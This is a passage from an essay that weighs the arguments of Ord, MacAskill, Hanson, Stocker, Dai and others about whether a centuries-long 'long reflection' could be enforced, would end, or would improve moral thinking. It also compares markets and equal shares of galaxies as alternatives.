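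He also asks why anyone would keep to the plan. He counts 500 generations in 10,000 years, each making sacrifices for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to condemn living people to hold up a floor on which others would one day dance. Longer lives might let people see the end of the reflection, but life extension is one of the decisions the reflection was meant to examine. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion from 2021, doubts that any government could fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid every treatment that extended life past 120 until philosophers had finished deliberating.

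If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain an enormous prize, each group has a reason to go before the others. Some people keep costly agreements, and others can punish those who break them, so Stocker goes too far in concluding that once everyone understood this incentive, they would know the reflection could not last. But one successful breakout is enough to end the wait. If 20 groups were able to leave and each had only a 1 per cent chance per century of doing so, the probability that all of them would stay for a thousand years would be about 13 per cent. Stocker therefore expects that only authoritarian institutions could make people wait, and creating them is itself a choice that might be irreversible.

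One solution he considers is to make the reflection short. By the estimates he cites, a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, while all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations. Such a machine could repeat all of that thinking in a millionth of a second. But people would still have to wait for someone to build it, and they would have to trust the builder.

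Ord's answers appear in the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the writer Wei Dai. He would not set up a formal structure for the reflection, because moral progress over the past three thousand years had none and a formal process could get stuck. Only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading throughout the galaxy, would have to wait until people had found a low-risk version or learned that the risk was unavoidable. Meanwhile, people could build narrower, safer tools. In *The Precipice* he preferred only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

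This plan is much less oppressive than the one Stocker attacks. It still requires stopping every country and company from building superintelligence for centuries, while ordinary progress makes building it easier. Ord says he is describing "an ideally managed world", which is fair for a philosophical goal but leaves the question of enforcement unanswered.

### How much change to prevent

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the problem extends beyond a few dramatic technologies. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Cities that grew up around the car, for instance, could in principle go back to trams. He says that preventing this kind of drift for centuries would require far stronger control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that such control would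 amount to world government.

Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all change. Another participant in the 2021 discussion would forbid only changes that are irreversible in principle and allow those that are merely very hard to undo. A good reply from Hanson's side is that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if difficulty does not count. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from many small decisions, each reversible at the time. A narrow ban would let that happen during the reflection, while a ban broad enough to stop it would need something close to the control that Hanson fears.

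Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a world devoted to discussion would come to see it as proper, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small minority could keep it going forever. If nine in ten people had to agree, for example, just over a tenth could block the end. As with the smallpox stocks, the outcome would depend on what happened by default when people disagreed. If settlement instead went ahead unless nine in ten objected, there would hardly be a reflection.

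Some longtermists accept part of this but think the alternatives are worse. One wrote in the 2021 discussion that an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future in which economic pressure had stripped away everything people now value. The writer added that most human societies changed very little before the Industrial Revolution, so people may tolerate a static world fairly well. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by software copies of human brains, which many readers found horrifying. Hanson replied in the discussion that such a world would contain more of what he values than the present one does, and that he would prefer even an unconstrained version of it to an eternal reflection.

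### Whether people would think better

The value of waiting depends on learning, and critics dispute that a society at rest would learn much about ethics. Stocker doubts that philosophers work better in isolation from events. He also suspects that there may be no single answer to find, since Athens and Sparta, for example, realised goods that no single city could have combined. MacAskill allows that some disagreements may prove permanent, and suggests that one part of civilisation could then pursue art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. This compromise might satisfy people who want different things for themselves, but not someone who thinks that what happens in the other part is an atrocity.

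Larks argues that people suffer for false beliefs in war and commerce, and that without such pressure the ideas that spread will be those that are fun to believe or useful for shaming rivals. If growth also stopped, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments as weapons. His history is selective. He cites Japan's long isolation as an example of a society that shut out the world without any great advance. But slave traders profited from commerce for centuries, and it was largely a moral campaign that turned opinion against them. Competition is a much less reliable test of whether a practice is right than of whether a belief about ships or crops is true. His point about growth is stronger, but it counts only against a reflection that stops growth. He admits that the proposal may not require this, and would rather people reflected while the economy grew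 and they settled space.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether past moral progress might have been luck, in which case a thousand years of reflection could undo it. MacAskill answered that reason is a weak force but does influence what people come to believe. The long reflection is meant to give reason time to have that influence before anyone takes a drastic step.

Dai doubts that time is the main thing people lack. He thinks more reflection will not by itself remove faults such as overconfidence, a hunger for status and weakness for bad but plausible arguments. He would therefore call the period a long self-correction, and says it might fail. He also does not think humanity can become secure first and reflect afterwards, because flawed people could lead the process astray or end it too soon. Ord largely agrees about these faults. He expects such traps to develop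 slowly enough for people to notice them, and admits that putting safety strictly before reflection is a simplification.

### Markets and competing societies

If a planned reflection requires a dangerous amount of power, people could instead rely on markets. Governments would break up monopolies, tax activities that harm others, and let the future emerge from what people buy and sell. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but a world in which one person owned nearly everything and billions stayed poor could meet that condition. In a market, people's wishes also count in proportion to their money, and people who are not yet born cannot bid. How many options markets keep open, and for whom, depends mainly on who owns what at the start.

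In a version MacAskill once sketched, ten billion people would each receive an equal share of the universe, about a thousand galaxies, and could then trade. Nobody would have to wait for a consensus, and a person with unusual values could pursue them in her own galaxies. He thought the result would be pretty good, but feared that if there is a correct moral view, many people would miss it. Forethought's *Better Futures* also discusses the problem of threats. Someone whose neighbours cannot bear cruelty could threaten to practise it in his own galaxies unless they paid him not to. Preventing this would require somebody to have the power to intervene everywhere.

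Hanson prefers competition between societies for a different reason. In his review of MacAskill's book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he accepts that competition may make values more alike in the long run, but guesses that a central body with the power to regulate competition would do so much faster. He suspects that many who want such a body think they already know the best values and fear that these would lose, though he doesn't accuse MacAskill of this. MacAskill expects competition to favour the militarily strong, while Hanson expects regulators to entrench themselves. Both have happened before, but never with AI systems that could enforce the winner's rules indefinitely.

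Dividing the galaxies into equal shares would avoid some of this dispute, but somebody would have to choose the date. If it happened this year, each person alive today would own a thousand galaxies, and everyone born later would have only what the owners gave them.
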